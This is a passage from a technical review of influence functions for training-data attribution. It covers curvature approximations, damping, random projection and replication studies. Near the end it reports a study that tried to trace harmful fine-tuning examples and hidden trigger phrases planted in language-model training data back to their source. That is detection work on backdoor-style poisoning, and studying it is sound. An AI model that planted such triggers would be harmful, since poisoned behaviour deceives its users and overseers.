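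Systematic errors in the curvature can also leave rankings intact. Removing a group of examples reduces the curvature of the loss, but the influence function uses the inverse for the full training set, which is too small. In the simplest case, where the group consists of copies of one example and supplies a share $s$ of the damped curvature in its direction, the predicted change in a linear model's output is too small by a factor of about $1/(1-s)$. This factor is 1.25 for a share of 20% and 2 for a share of 50%. The ranking stays the same if the factor is similar for all groups, but it can change if the factors differ. For example, a group with a predicted effect of 8 and a factor of 2 has a corrected effect of 16, which is larger than the 12.5 for a group with a predicted effect of 10 and a factor of 1.25.

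Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested influence-function predictions of the effect of removing groups of training examples, using logistic regression on five datasets. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups of 0.25% to 25% of the training examples, and made most of them coherent so that removing them would change the model a lot. The predicted effects were usually too small, sometimes by a wide margin, but their rank correlation with the effects measured by retraining was between 0.89 and 0.99. The correlation was lower, between 0.77 and 0.86, for groups of examples written by the same crowdworker in a dataset about whether one sentence implies another.

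Their theory does not guarantee such good rankings. On artificial data, they built groups for which the prediction had the wrong sign, and others for which the factor varied so much that the ranking failed. They did not explain why real datasets behave better, and they did not test neural networks.

A Newton step corrects the main error by using the curvature of the remaining data, but it needs a new inverse for every group. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, calculate how much this helps in logistic regression with Gaussian inputs. For $k$ randomly chosen examples, the error in the weights is of order

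$$\frac{kp}{n^2}\ \text{for the Newton step},\qquad \frac{k^{3/2}p^{1/2}+k^{1/2}p^{3/2}}{n^2}\ \text{for the influence function},$$

apart from logarithms and provided that $p$ is much larger than $k$ and both are much smaller than $\sqrt n$. With 100 times as many weights as removed examples, the Newton step is about ten times as accurate. Removing $k$ random examples moves the weights by an amount of order $\sqrt{kp}/n$, so the relative error of the influence function is of order $(k+p)/n$. As with inversion bias, the ratio of weights to examples determines how far off the sizes are.

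### How much data does a reliable estimate need?

Fisher, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics*, give a guarantee for generalised linear models, such as logistic regression. Their target is $I(z)$, the effect of an example $z$ on the weights when the loss covers the whole data distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate $I_n(z)$ from $n$ examples satisfies

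$$\|I_n(z)-I(z)\|_{H_\star}^2\le C\,\frac{R^2p_\star^2}{\mu_\star n}\,\log^3\frac p\delta,$$

once $n$ is large enough. Here $H_\star$ is the true Hessian, $\mu_\star$ is its smallest eigenvalue, $R$ limits how fast the curvature changes as the weights move, and $C$ reflects how much gradients and Hessians vary between examples. The quantity $p_\star$ is also called an effective dimension, but it differs from $d_\lambda$. It adds up the variance of the gradients in each direction divided by the curvature there, and equals $p$ if the model is a correct description of the data and the loss is its negative log-likelihood.

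The squared error falls as $1/n$, but the guarantee requires a positive-definite Hessian (every eigenvalue above zero). If the smallest eigenvalue is 100 times smaller and nothing else changes, reaching the same bound takes 100 times as many examples. The subscript on the left means that the squared error in each direction is multiplied by the curvature there, so errors in flat directions count for little. Without this weighting, the bound grows by another factor of $1/\mu_\star$.

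In simulations with nine weights, the error fell at the predicted rate. On two real datasets the rate sometimes differed, but the error stayed below the bound. Fisher and colleagues then fine-tuned two language models, BART-base to answer questions and DistilGPT-2 to continue a text. The Hessians of these models had negative eigenvalues, so the guarantee did not apply, and the researchers added just enough damping to make the calculation stable. They used the influence scores from their largest samples, which had 5,000 and 2,000 examples, as reference values.

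For question answering, the error fell by a factor of ten as the sample grew from 40 to 300 examples. For text continuation, it hardly changed with sample size and varied widely. Since each sample size also produced a different fine-tuned model, these errors do not come from the curvature alone. In some cases, sample size also changed the interpretation, because the most influential questions tended to share the test question's form in small samples and its topic in larger ones.

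Fisher and colleagues also tried a method that keeps only the steepest directions. In question answering, it had the smallest error for samples of up to 200 examples, but no advantage for larger ones. One would expect this if the small samples contained little usable information about the flat directions.

### Choosing the damping

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, measured how damping affects LDS, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs of retrained models. As damping increased, LDS typically rose to a peak and then fell. For one version of the influence function, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled LDS. The best damping value differed between datasets and models.

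The LDS peak is consistent with a trade-off between noise and suppressed directions, but LDS cannot isolate the effect of noise because damping also changes what the influence function estimates. Searching for the peak also takes a lot of compute, since each LDS measurement relies on many retrained models.

Wang and colleagues therefore propose a rule that needs no retraining. For a query gradient $g$, they compute

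$$\xi=\frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1t_3}},\qquad t_k=g^\top(F+\lambda I)^{-k}F\,g,$$

where $F$ is the average of $gg^\top$ over the training gradients, a common stand-in for the Hessian. The ratio $\xi$ measures how evenly the damped inverse weights the directions that matter for the query. It is near 1 when they all get about the same weight, and small when a few flat ones get far more than the rest. The rule picks the damping at which the average $\xi$ over a set of queries is 0.5. In six settings, this gave much better results than no damping and often came close to the best LDS. Setting the damping to a fixed percentile of the eigenvalues did not work consistently. The threshold of 0.5 comes from experiments rather than theory, although 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well.

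### Random projection

Storing a full gradient for every training example is impractical for large networks, so many attribution methods first compress the gradients with a random $m\times p$ matrix $S$. With a query gradient $q$, the score becomes

$$(Sg)^\top\left(SFS^\top+\lambda I\right)^{-1}Sq.$$

Preserving the distances between gradients does not ensure that the inverse stays accurate after projection. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, the usual justification for projecting, guarantees only that a fairly small number of projected dimensions $m$, the sketch size, preserves those distances. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how sketch size affects the accuracy of the inverse.

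Without damping, the projection dimension $m$ must be at least the rank of $F$, the number of its nonzero eigenvalues. If $m$ is smaller, the projection maps some combination of training gradients to zero. Its projected self-influence is then zero although the true value is positive, so no guarantee on the relative error is possible. If $m$ is at least the rank, standard continuous projections preserve every score between training gradients exactly. In large networks the rank is often close to the number of training examples, so a million examples could require a million dimensions.

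With damping, the effective dimension replaces the rank. A sketch size of order $d_\lambda/\varepsilon^2$ is enough to ensure, with high probability, that the error of every score between training gradients is at most

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{g^\top F^{-1}g}\,\sqrt{q^\top F^{-1}q},$$

where $F^{-1}$ inverts only the nonzero eigenvalues. The proof relies on the fact that the projection only has to preserve $F+\lambda I$, and not $F$ itself. In a direction with curvature 0.01 and damping of 0.1, an error of half the curvature changes the sum by less than 5%. Hu and colleagues also prove that for Gaussian projections this sketch size is the best possible in the worst case.

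The guarantee is weak for flat directions because the error limit contains undamped inverses. In the 100-weight model with damping of 0.1 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, a unit gradient along a steep direction has a self-influence of 0.91, and the permitted error is 0.1. Along a flat direction, the self-influence is 9.1 and the permitted error is 10. The projection could therefore reduce the flat direction's score to zero and still satisfy the bound.

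| Case | Sketch size, apart from constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| No damping, training gradients | $\operatorname{rank}(F)$ |
| Damping, training gradients | $d_\lambda/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Damping, K-FAC with a separate projection for each factor | Product of the factors' effective dimensions, divided by $\varepsilon^4$ |
| Damping, extra error for new queries | $\operatorname{rank}(F)/\varepsilon^2$ |

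Projecting the two K-FAC factors separately saves memory, but halving the error then takes 16 times the sketch size instead of four times. New queries introduce another source of error, which Hu and colleagues call leakage. Part of a new query's gradient can lie in directions where $F$ has no curvature. Training gradients have no component in those directions, so this part doesn't affect the true score, but the projection mixes it with the rest of the gradient. The bound on this error contains a term in $1/\lambda^2$, and the proof again requires a sketch size that grows with the rank.

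Hu and colleagues tested the theory on three small image classifiers, each trained on 5,000 examples. Once the sketch size reached roughly the effective dimension, the error began to fall as predicted, and leakage also shrank quickly. The sketch size had to be 10 to 100 times the effective dimension to get close to the best attainable LDS. If it has to be 100 times, projection saves nothing once the effective dimension exceeds 50, because the sketch size is then above 5,000 and the full rank is at most 5,000.

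More damping typically made the projection more accurate, but LDS was usually highest at an intermediate value. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the damping first, using a large sketch and a validation set. With the damping fixed, they increase the sketch size until it is a sufficient multiple of the effective dimension. Their theory compares projected scores with unprojected damped scores, not with retraining. By that standard, projection can safely discard flat directions, but Hu and colleagues cite evidence that these directions may matter for predicting the effects of retraining.

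## Which curvature approximations damage influence scores?

EK-FAC, the usual choice for influence functions on large networks, simplifies the Hessian in three ways, and K-FAC adds a fourth. These simplifications cause bias that more data cannot remove.

### From the exact Hessian to K-FAC

The Gauss-Newton matrix leaves out the curvature of the network function. This does little harm if the network fits nearly every training example or is very wide. Hong and colleagues describe another favourable case, networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, which turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output of such a network is linear in the weights of any single layer, as long as no unit switches on or off. The omitted curvature then contains only terms that link weights in different layers, which the next simplification removes anyway.

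The next simplification is the block-diagonal approximation, which ignores curvature between layers so that software can invert each layer's block separately. Suppose the two weights in the report's first example, with Hessian $\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$, belong to different layers. The approximation keeps the 5s and drops the 4s, so every direction has curvature 5. The training examples with gradients $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ then get the same influence, although the true values differ by a factor of nine.

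The approximation is harmless if the layers affect the network's outputs in unrelated ways. Hong and colleagues cite a proof that the links between layers become negligible as the number of classes grows, which is encouraging for language models because they choose among tens of thousands of tokens. But the proof covers only linear models and networks with one hidden layer, at random initial weights.

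Even a single block can be too large. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has $10^{12}$ entries. For each example, the gradient of a weight is the layer input $a$ it multiplies times the slope $s$ of the loss with respect to the output it feeds. K-FAC uses this structure to replace the average of a product with the product of two averages:

$$\mathbb E\big[aa^\top\otimes ss^\top\big]\approx\mathbb E\big[aa^\top\big]\otimes\mathbb E\big[ss^\top\big],$$

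where $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The two averages have only two million entries between them. The replacement is exact if the inputs and slopes are independent.

If a layer has one weight, and its input and slope are each 2 on half the examples and 0 on the rest, K-FAC multiplies their mean squares and gets a curvature of $2\times2=4$. The true value is 8 if the input and slope are nonzero on the same examples, and 0 if they are never nonzero together. EK-FAC gets both cases right because it measures the average squared gradient along each of K-FAC's eigenvectors. With more than one weight, it ignores correlations between the gradient's components along different eigenvectors.

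*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) notes that EK-FAC is provably at least as accurate as K-FAC in the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared errors over all entries. This guarantee applies to the matrix, not its inverse.

| Step | What it discards | When this is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | Curvature of the network function | The network fits nearly every example, or is very wide |
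| Gauss-Newton to block-diagonal | Links between layers | Layers affect the outputs in unrelated ways |
| Block-diagonal to EK-FAC | Links between K-FAC's eigenvectors within a layer | K-FAC's eigenvectors match those of the true block |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | The measured curvature along each eigenvector | Layer inputs and slopes are independent |

EK-FAC has some noise as well as bias because it computes gradients using labels drawn at random from the model's own predictions, usually one per input. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that repeating EK-FAC on Pythia-2.8B with the same settings sometimes gave different results. The random labels are one possible cause.

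### The cost of each step in small networks

Hong and colleagues measured how much each step damages influence scores, using networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. They trained fully connected tanh networks, with roughly 1,000 to 10,000 weights, on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. They varied the networks' depth and width and the length of training. For each setting, they computed the LDS from 100 random halves of the training set, with 50 training runs on each. They used no damping, but discarded eigenvalues smaller than 0.0001 in magnitude.

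They also measured the error of each approximate inverse. They multiplied a training gradient by the approximate inverse and then by the exact Hessian, which would give back the original gradient if the inverse were exact, and recorded how far the result was from that gradient.

More accurate matrices generally gave better influence scores. The exact Hessian did at least as well as the Gauss-Newton matrix, and then came the block-diagonal version, EK-FAC and K-FAC, in that order. The table splits the total change from the exact Hessian to K-FAC into steps. Each cell gives the step's share of the added error, then its share of the lost LDS, both in percent.

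| Setting | To Gauss-Newton | To block-diagonal | To EK-FAC | To K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 8, width 16, 10 epochs | 4 / 72 | 7 / 13 | 30 / −2 | 60 / 18 |
| Depth 8, width 16, 100 epochs | 3 / 19 | 13 / 26 | 27 / 30 | 58 / 24 |
| Depth 8, width 16, 1,000 epochs | 0 / 5 | 8 / 47 | 51 / 9 | 41 / 39 |
| Depth 1, width 16, 100 epochs | 0 / 12 | 7 / 9 | 29 / 34 | 65 / 46 |
| Depth 4, width 16, 100 epochs | 0 / 40 | 9 / 25 | 39 / 12 | 52 / 24 |
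| Depth 1, width 32, 100 epochs | 1 / 12 | 20 / 47 | 9 / 10 | 70 / 31 |
| Depth 1, width 64, 100 epochs | 4 / 19 | 22 / 25 | 39 / 21 | 35 / 35 |
| Depth 1, width 128, 100 epochs | 9 / 14 | 20 / 43 | 26 / 10 | 45 / 32 |

K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues caused 35% to 70% of the error and were the largest source in six of the eight settings. Hong and colleagues conclude that these eigenvalues account for most of both the error and the loss in influence quality, but their figures support only the claim about error. The eigenvalues caused 18% to 46% of the lost LDS and were the largest source of that loss in only two settings. Ignoring the links between layers was the largest source in three.

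The error measure may explain part of this mismatch. If an approximation has the right eigenvectors but assigns curvature $\hat\mu$ to a direction whose curvature is $\mu$, the squared error in that direction is $(\mu/\hat\mu-1)^2$. An estimate ten times too small gives an error of 81, while one ten times too large gives 0.81. The measure therefore barely penalizes an approximation that overestimates curvature so much that it nearly removes a direction from the influence score.

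After ten epochs, the Gauss-Newton step caused 4% of the error but 72% of the lost LDS, the clearest example of a small error with a large effect. By 1,000 epochs, its share of the lost LDS had fallen to 5%, as expected once the network fits its training data. The differences between all the methods also shrank with training, so the block-diagonal step's 47% share at 1,000 epochs is of a smaller total.

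Every approximation got worse as networks got deeper. More of the curvature linked different layers, and K-FAC's eigenvectors matched those of the true blocks less well. EK-FAC cannot fix the eigenvector mismatch, because it changes only the eigenvalues.

These percentages are unlikely to carry over to large models, since they vary widely even among eight similar networks. Hong and colleagues tested no convolutional networks or transformers and did not vary the eigenvalue cutoff. They also warn that the uncertainty in LDS was considerable for deep networks and short training. The ordering of the methods is more likely to generalise than the size of each step, because each matrix in the chain discards more than the one before. The Gauss-Newton step is a particular concern for language models, because they finish training with substantial errors on many tokens and so do not meet the main condition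 for that step to be harmless.

### Refining EK-FAC with an iterative solver

LiSSA avoids the block-diagonal and Kronecker assumptions, but it converges slowly in flat directions. ASTRA, a method from Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, combines it with EK-FAC. To find $x=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g$ for a query gradient $g$, it starts from the EK-FAC answer and repeats

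$$x\leftarrow x-\alpha\,(P+\lambda I)^{-1}\big[(\tilde G+\lambda I)x-g\big],$$

where $P$ is the EK-FAC matrix, $\tilde G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix of a fresh batch, $\lambda$ is the damping and $\alpha$ is the step size. The bracket measures how far $x$ is from solving the equation. LiSSA has the same update without the EK-FAC factor in front.

Suppose a flat direction has curvature 0.01, EK-FAC estimates 0.02, and $g$ is 1 along it. Without damping or batch noise, the correct answer is 100 and EK-FAC gives 50. At 50, the bracket is $0.01\times50-1=-0.5$. With a step size of 1, ASTRA divides this by 0.02 and moves to 75, then to 87.5, halving the error each time. LiSSA with the same step size would move only from 50 to 50.5. If EK-FAC's estimate were less than half the true curvature, ASTRA's full steps would overshoot and diverge, which is one reason to use smaller steps. ASTRA corrects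 the errors of the last three steps in the chain, but not the difference between the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues compared ASTRA with EK-FAC at equal damping on two regression datasets, three image tasks with fully connected networks, ResNet-9 on 3,072 CIFAR-10 images, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. ASTRA had the higher LDS in almost every setting. Its LDS was about 0.5 in many settings with a single model, and often 0.6 after averaging influence scores from several models trained with different seeds. ASTRA took 200 to 300 extra iterations per query.

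The largest gain was on ResNet-9, where ASTRA with averaging reached an LDS of 0.6, against 0.25 for EK-FAC. Convolutional layers apply the same weights at every position in an image. To handle them, EK-FAC must also assume that derivatives at different positions are uncorrelated and that the statistics are the same at every position. On FashionMNIST, ASTRA's more accurate inverse helped much more after averaging over models. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that randomness in training mainly limited the single-model scores on this dataset. Averaging reduces that randomness but leaves any bias that the models share, so it helps most when the inverse is accurate.

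### Flat directions carry useful signal

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues then tested which directions produce the improvement. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, they computed the LDS using only the part of the solution along EK-FAC eigenvectors with curvature above a cutoff. The cutoffs ranged from 0.1 down to 0.00001, and the damping was only 0.0001. LDS dropped substantially when they kept only the steep directions. As the solver ran, LDS also kept rising after the steep directions had converged, because the flatter ones were still improving.

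Stopping LiSSA early loses much of this signal, because stopping after $J$ steps of size $\alpha$ acts roughly like adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping. For 200 steps of size 0.1, the added damping is 0.05, which is 500 times the damping used in this experiment.

Accurate attribution therefore depends partly on the directions that are hardest to estimate. Sampling noise is manageable in these experiments because the solver can use all 6,144 training images and average over many batches. For a language model, researchers usually estimate the curvature from a small part of the training text, which may contain little information about the flat directions. Running the solver for more steps on the same sample cannot add that information.

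The experiment is limited because its curves follow one arbitrary query per dataset and its eigenvectors come from EK-FAC rather than the true matrix. Each lower cutoff also adds directions, probably a great many, to those already included, so each flat direction may matter little on its own. The lowest cutoff was 0.00001, so the results do not show whether even flatter directions are useful.

### Links between layers in language models

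Granziol and Juarev provide the most direct evidence on the block-diagonal step for language models. They multiplied the exact Hessian by a random vector $v$ spread over all layers. Then, for each layer, they set the rest of $v$ to zero, multiplied again, and compared the two results within that layer. If no curvature linked the layers, the relative error between the two results would be 0 and their cosine similarity would be 1.

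| Model | Transformer layers | Relative error | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.6B, Wikipedia text | 28 | 0.94 ± 0.06 | 0.31 ± 0.12 |
| DeepSeek 1.3B coder, fine-tuned on code | 24 | 1.21 ± 0.15 | 0.004 ± 0.127 |

Granziol and Juarev take both results as evidence of strong links between layers. A consistency check supports this for Qwen but not for the coder. With a random vector, the contribution of a layer's own weights should be roughly perpendicular to that of the other layers. The two contributions and their sum then form a right triangle, so the squares of the relative error and the cosine should add up to 1. Averaged over layers and including the spread in the table, they add up to 1.0 for Qwen and 1.5 for the coder.

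Rounding error is a likely explanation for the coder's result. Granziol and Juarev fine-tuned the model in mixed precision, and the average difference between its two products was only 0.004, less than the typical error of 0.01 they give for finite differences in 16-bit arithmetic. For Qwen the difference was 0.08.

Many weak links between layers could produce Qwen's result. The other 27 layers together contributed about eight times the squared length of a layer's own contribution, or about 0.3 times each if they contributed equally. The test may understate what K-FAC discards, because it treats a whole transformer layer as one block, while K-FAC separates the weight matrices within it.

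However, the error on a random vector is a poor guide to the damage to influence scores, because multiplying by the Hessian gives the most weight to steep directions, whereas an influence score uses the inverse, which gives the most weight to flat ones. In the two-weight example, the random-vector test gives a typical relative error of $4/\sqrt{5^2+4^2}\approx0.62$. Without damping, dropping the links removes the ninefold difference between the two training examples. With damping of 100, dropping them changes each score by only about 4%, although the test result is the same.

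Gradients also differ from random vectors because they lie largely along a few steep directions. The test used the exact Hessian, so some of the links it detected may belong to the part of the Hessian that the Gauss-Newton matrix omits, before K-FAC approximates anything. The result shows that Qwen's Hessian is far from block-diagonal, but measuring how much dropping the links harms influence scores would require computing the scores with and without them and comparing both against retraining.

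### Does eigenvalue correction help language models?

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found little difference between EK-FAC and K-FAC in a GPT-2-type model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. EK-FAC should have done clearly better if wrong K-FAC eigenvalues were a major problem in language models. For queries that depended on one of four grammatical constructions, they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained that construction. The average share was 56.1% for EK-FAC and 55.9% for K-FAC with damping of 0.1, and 55.4% and 55.0% with damping of 0.01.

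This does not contradict the results on digit images, because the measure is different. A method can retrieve sentences with the right construction and still poorly predict the effect of removing them. The measure was also insensitive to large changes in the ranking. When Sindlinger and colleagues compressed the query gradients with a low-rank approximation instead of a random projection, the rank correlation with the other scores was only 0.20 to 0.75, but the share of correct sentences was at most 6 percentage points below the best method's.

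The eigenvalue correction barely changed the ranking. EK-FAC and K-FAC scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.97 in a check on 16 pairs of queries per construction. Damping, which Hong and colleagues did not use, may have hidden errors in the small eigenvalues. Sindlinger and colleagues also scaled every curvature-corrected gradient to the same length, which removes any error that affects only a gradient's length.

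Retraining tests EK-FAC more directly. In three language-model settings, *dattri-LLM* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.66, 0.43 and 0.40 between EK-FAC scores and a retraining reference. Projecting the two sides of each layer's gradient down to 64 dimensions changed these to 0.70, 0.42 and 0.30, so the compression noticeably reduced agreement only in the third setting. Scoring plain K-FAC against the same reference, at several levels of damping, would show whether its eigenvalue errors matter for predicting the effects of retraining.

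## Do influence functions hold up when studies are repeated?

Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between influence scores and retraining in one small network. Later groups tested language models and larger image networks. Several found that influence scores matched retraining poorly in the larger image networks, but the claim that depth causes the mismatch has not held up well. None of these studies exactly repeats an earlier one, and the language-model studies are new tests with their own standards of success.

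### Fragility in image networks

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) began with networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. They trained on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, then removed training examples one at a time and continued training from the existing weights. They compared the change in loss on the worst-predicted test flower with the influence scores of the top sixth of training examples.

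With weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, the rank correlation was 0.97. Without it, the correlation was 0.51, and the Hessian had no inverse until Basu and colleagues added damping of 0.001. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and eight-layer networks also had much lower correlations than shallow ones. Basu and colleagues suspected that the first-order approximation was at fault, because the largest Hessian eigenvalue grew with depth. Noisy curvature can't explain these results, since the exact Hessian has no sampling noise for the training loss.

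They then tested standard image networks, using the 40 most influential training examples for one test image at a time. The table gives the rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss and for one with median loss.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
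|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Many of the smaller differences are weak evidence, because the correlation between two unrelated rankings of 40 examples has a standard deviation of about 0.16. The gap between the small convolutional network and ResNet-50 is far too large to be due to chance. The benefit of weight decay is less consistent, since three of the five networks did better without it on CIFAR-10.

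The results also depended on which training examples were chosen. In the small convolutional network, the scores matched retraining well for the most influential examples but poorly for examples near the 30th percentile. Errors of similar size in every score would obscure the small scores first, as in the earlier example with 500 weights.

For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. But the retraining was unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the network for two more epochs without removing any images, the loss fell by 0.68 on one test image and rose by 0.07 on the other. Removing one training image would probably change the loss much less, so even perfect influence scores could have correlated poorly with the measured changes.

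### A partial replication

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size. They found no significant effect of depth or width on the correlation, although weight decay still improved it. They attribute the conflict with the original study to its lack of repeats and statistical tests. This is plausible for width, because the drop from 0.82 to 0.56 is less than two standard errors when each correlation uses at most 25 training examples.

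However, Epifano and colleagues changed the experiment in a way that could hide a depth effect. After removing an example, they retrained only the last layer and computed influence only for its weights. With the lower layers fixed, the usual classification loss is convex in the last layer's weights, however deep the network is, so the task is close to logistic regression, where influence functions work well. They also removed the examples with the highest loss rather than those with the highest influence. Their result casts doubt on the depth and width trends but does not refute them.

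The failure on larger networks did recur. In ten runs each on a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13, the correlation was significant only for the small network on MNIST, and it fell sharply as the number of weights increased.

Epifano and colleagues blame the evaluation instead of the scores. One complaint is that rank correlation can be high even when the predicted sizes are wrong. They show two cases with a correlation of about 0.85, only one of which has accurate sizes. This matters for anyone who needs the size of an effect, but rank correlation is reasonable for someone who only needs the order.

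Their complaint about retraining is more serious. On Iris, the test loss settled smoothly after they removed an example. On MNIST it jumped around, which suggests that the network had left the minimum where they computed its influence scores. Removing one example also changes the average loss much less in a large dataset. Each example has a weight of about 0.0067 in Iris but only 0.000017 in MNIST, so the effect of removing one from MNIST is harder to distinguish from other changes.

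### Five differences between influence and retraining

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues measured where the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining comes from. They started with retraining from the original random weights and moved step by step towards the influence estimate.

| Difference | What changes at this step |
|---|---|
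| Warm-start gap | Retraining starts from the trained weights instead of the original random ones |
| Proximity gap | A penalty keeps the new weights close to the trained ones |
| Non-convergence gap | A new loss, which the trained weights already minimise, replaces the training loss |
| Linearisation error | Simple local approximations replace the network and its loss |
| Solver error | An approximate method such as LiSSA replaces the exact solution |

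The proximity gap comes from damping. Adding $\tfrac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta_s\|^2$ to the loss, where $\theta_s$ are the trained weights, adds $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue of its Hessian. A damped influence function therefore approximates retraining with a penalty for moving away from $\theta_s$.

The non-convergence gap arises because most training stops before the loss reaches a minimum. If training then continues without one example, both the missing example and the extra training change the weights, and the extra training can have a much larger effect.

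Bae and colleagues tested logistic regression, fully connected networks, an autoencoder, four types of convolutional network and a small transformer language model. They removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and measured how much the outputs changed at each step. The first three differences dominated in the neural networks, and in most of these networks the linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller.

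Unlike Basu and colleagues, they did not find a strong relationship between depth and any of the five differences. Weight decay reduced all five, which agrees with Basu and colleagues' results. But they varied depth and weight decay only in a fully connected network on a tenth of MNIST, so this is also weak evidence about deep networks in general.

### The proximal Bregman response

After the first three steps, the quantity that remains is what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response. For a removed example $z$, it is the set of weights that minimises

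$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),f(\theta_s,x_i)\big)-\frac1N L(z,\theta)+\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta_s\|^2,$$

where $f(\theta,x_i)$ is the network's output for training input $x_i$. The Bregman divergence $D_i$ compares a new output $y$ with the old output $y_s$:

$$D_i(y,y_s)=L_i(y)-L_i(y_s)-\nabla L_i(y_s)^\top(y-y_s).$$

This is the height of the loss at $y$ above its tangent at $y_s$. It is zero when the output has not changed, and it can't be negative if the loss is convex in the output. For half the squared error, it is $\tfrac12(y-y_s)^2$, which does not depend on the training label.

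The first term therefore keeps the network's predictions close to their current values, including the mistaken ones. The second raises the loss on $z$, so the network partly unlearns it. The third keeps the weights close to their current values. An influence function computed with damping $\lambda$ and the Gauss-Newton matrix locally approximates the solution.

Suppose a model has one weight $w$, which is also its prediction for every example. There are 100 training examples with an average target of 5, the loss is half the squared error, and training stopped early at $w=4$. One example has a target of 14. Retraining to convergence without it moves $w$ to 4.909, a rise of 0.909. The rise comes from finishing the training, which would have taken $w$ to 5 with the example included. Removing the example lowers the converged weight by 0.091.

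Without damping, the proximal Bregman response lowers $w$ by 0.101, and the influence function predicts a drop of 0.100. Both are close to the effect of removal alone. With damping of 1, both give a drop of 0.050, which underestimates the effect of removal by almost half.

### Does the new question rescue the old use?

Influence functions matched the proximal Bregman response much better than they matched retraining. The table shows rank correlations for the change in test loss on a tenth of MNIST.

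| Network | Retraining from the original random weights | Retraining from the trained weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The high correlations show that the linear approximation and the solver usually worked. We can learn little from them about damping or early stopping, because the reference includes both. As in the one-weight example, heavy damping can make influence scores agree better with this reference while making them worse at predicting the effects of removal.

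The low correlations are not directly comparable with those that Basu and colleagues report for standard image networks, because theirs cover only the 40 most influential examples for each test image. Most randomly chosen examples have tiny effects, which the randomness of training can easily hide. With 20 examples, correlations between unrelated rankings vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.23.

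Whether the reply succeeds depends on the claim. Knowing which examples the trained network would react to most strongly is enough to find mislabelled ones, and Bae and colleagues report that the proximal Bregman response works for this. The claim that a model would have behaved differently if it had never seen a document is about retraining, and the proximal Bregman response doesn't support it without separate evidence that the response agrees with the results of retraining.

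### Fine-tuned language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion weights each. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They compared LiSSA, a faster approximation called DataInf, and the plain inner product of gradients with RepSim, which doesn't use gradients. RepSim ranks training examples by how similar the model's internal representation of each example is to its representation of the query.

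One task mixed 20 examples of harmful answers with benign ones and measured how often the top-ranked example for a harmful output was also harmful. The table shows the results for Llama 2.

| Harmful : benign examples | Gradient product | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 : 20 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| 20 : 60 | 29.2% | 40.8% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| 20 : 230 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |

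Choosing at random from the last mixture would be right 8% of the time. If the errors varied from query to query, accuracy would stay near that level, so accuracies of 0.1% and 0.3% suggest a systematic fault. A few benign examples may have had such large gradients that they ranked at the top for almost every query.

The results were similar in other tasks. With five different trigger phrases hidden in the training data, DataInf's top example had the right trigger for 26% of Llama 2 queries, compared with 100% for RepSim. But influence methods did well on arithmetic questions, where DataInf's top example was of the same type as the query 99% of the time.

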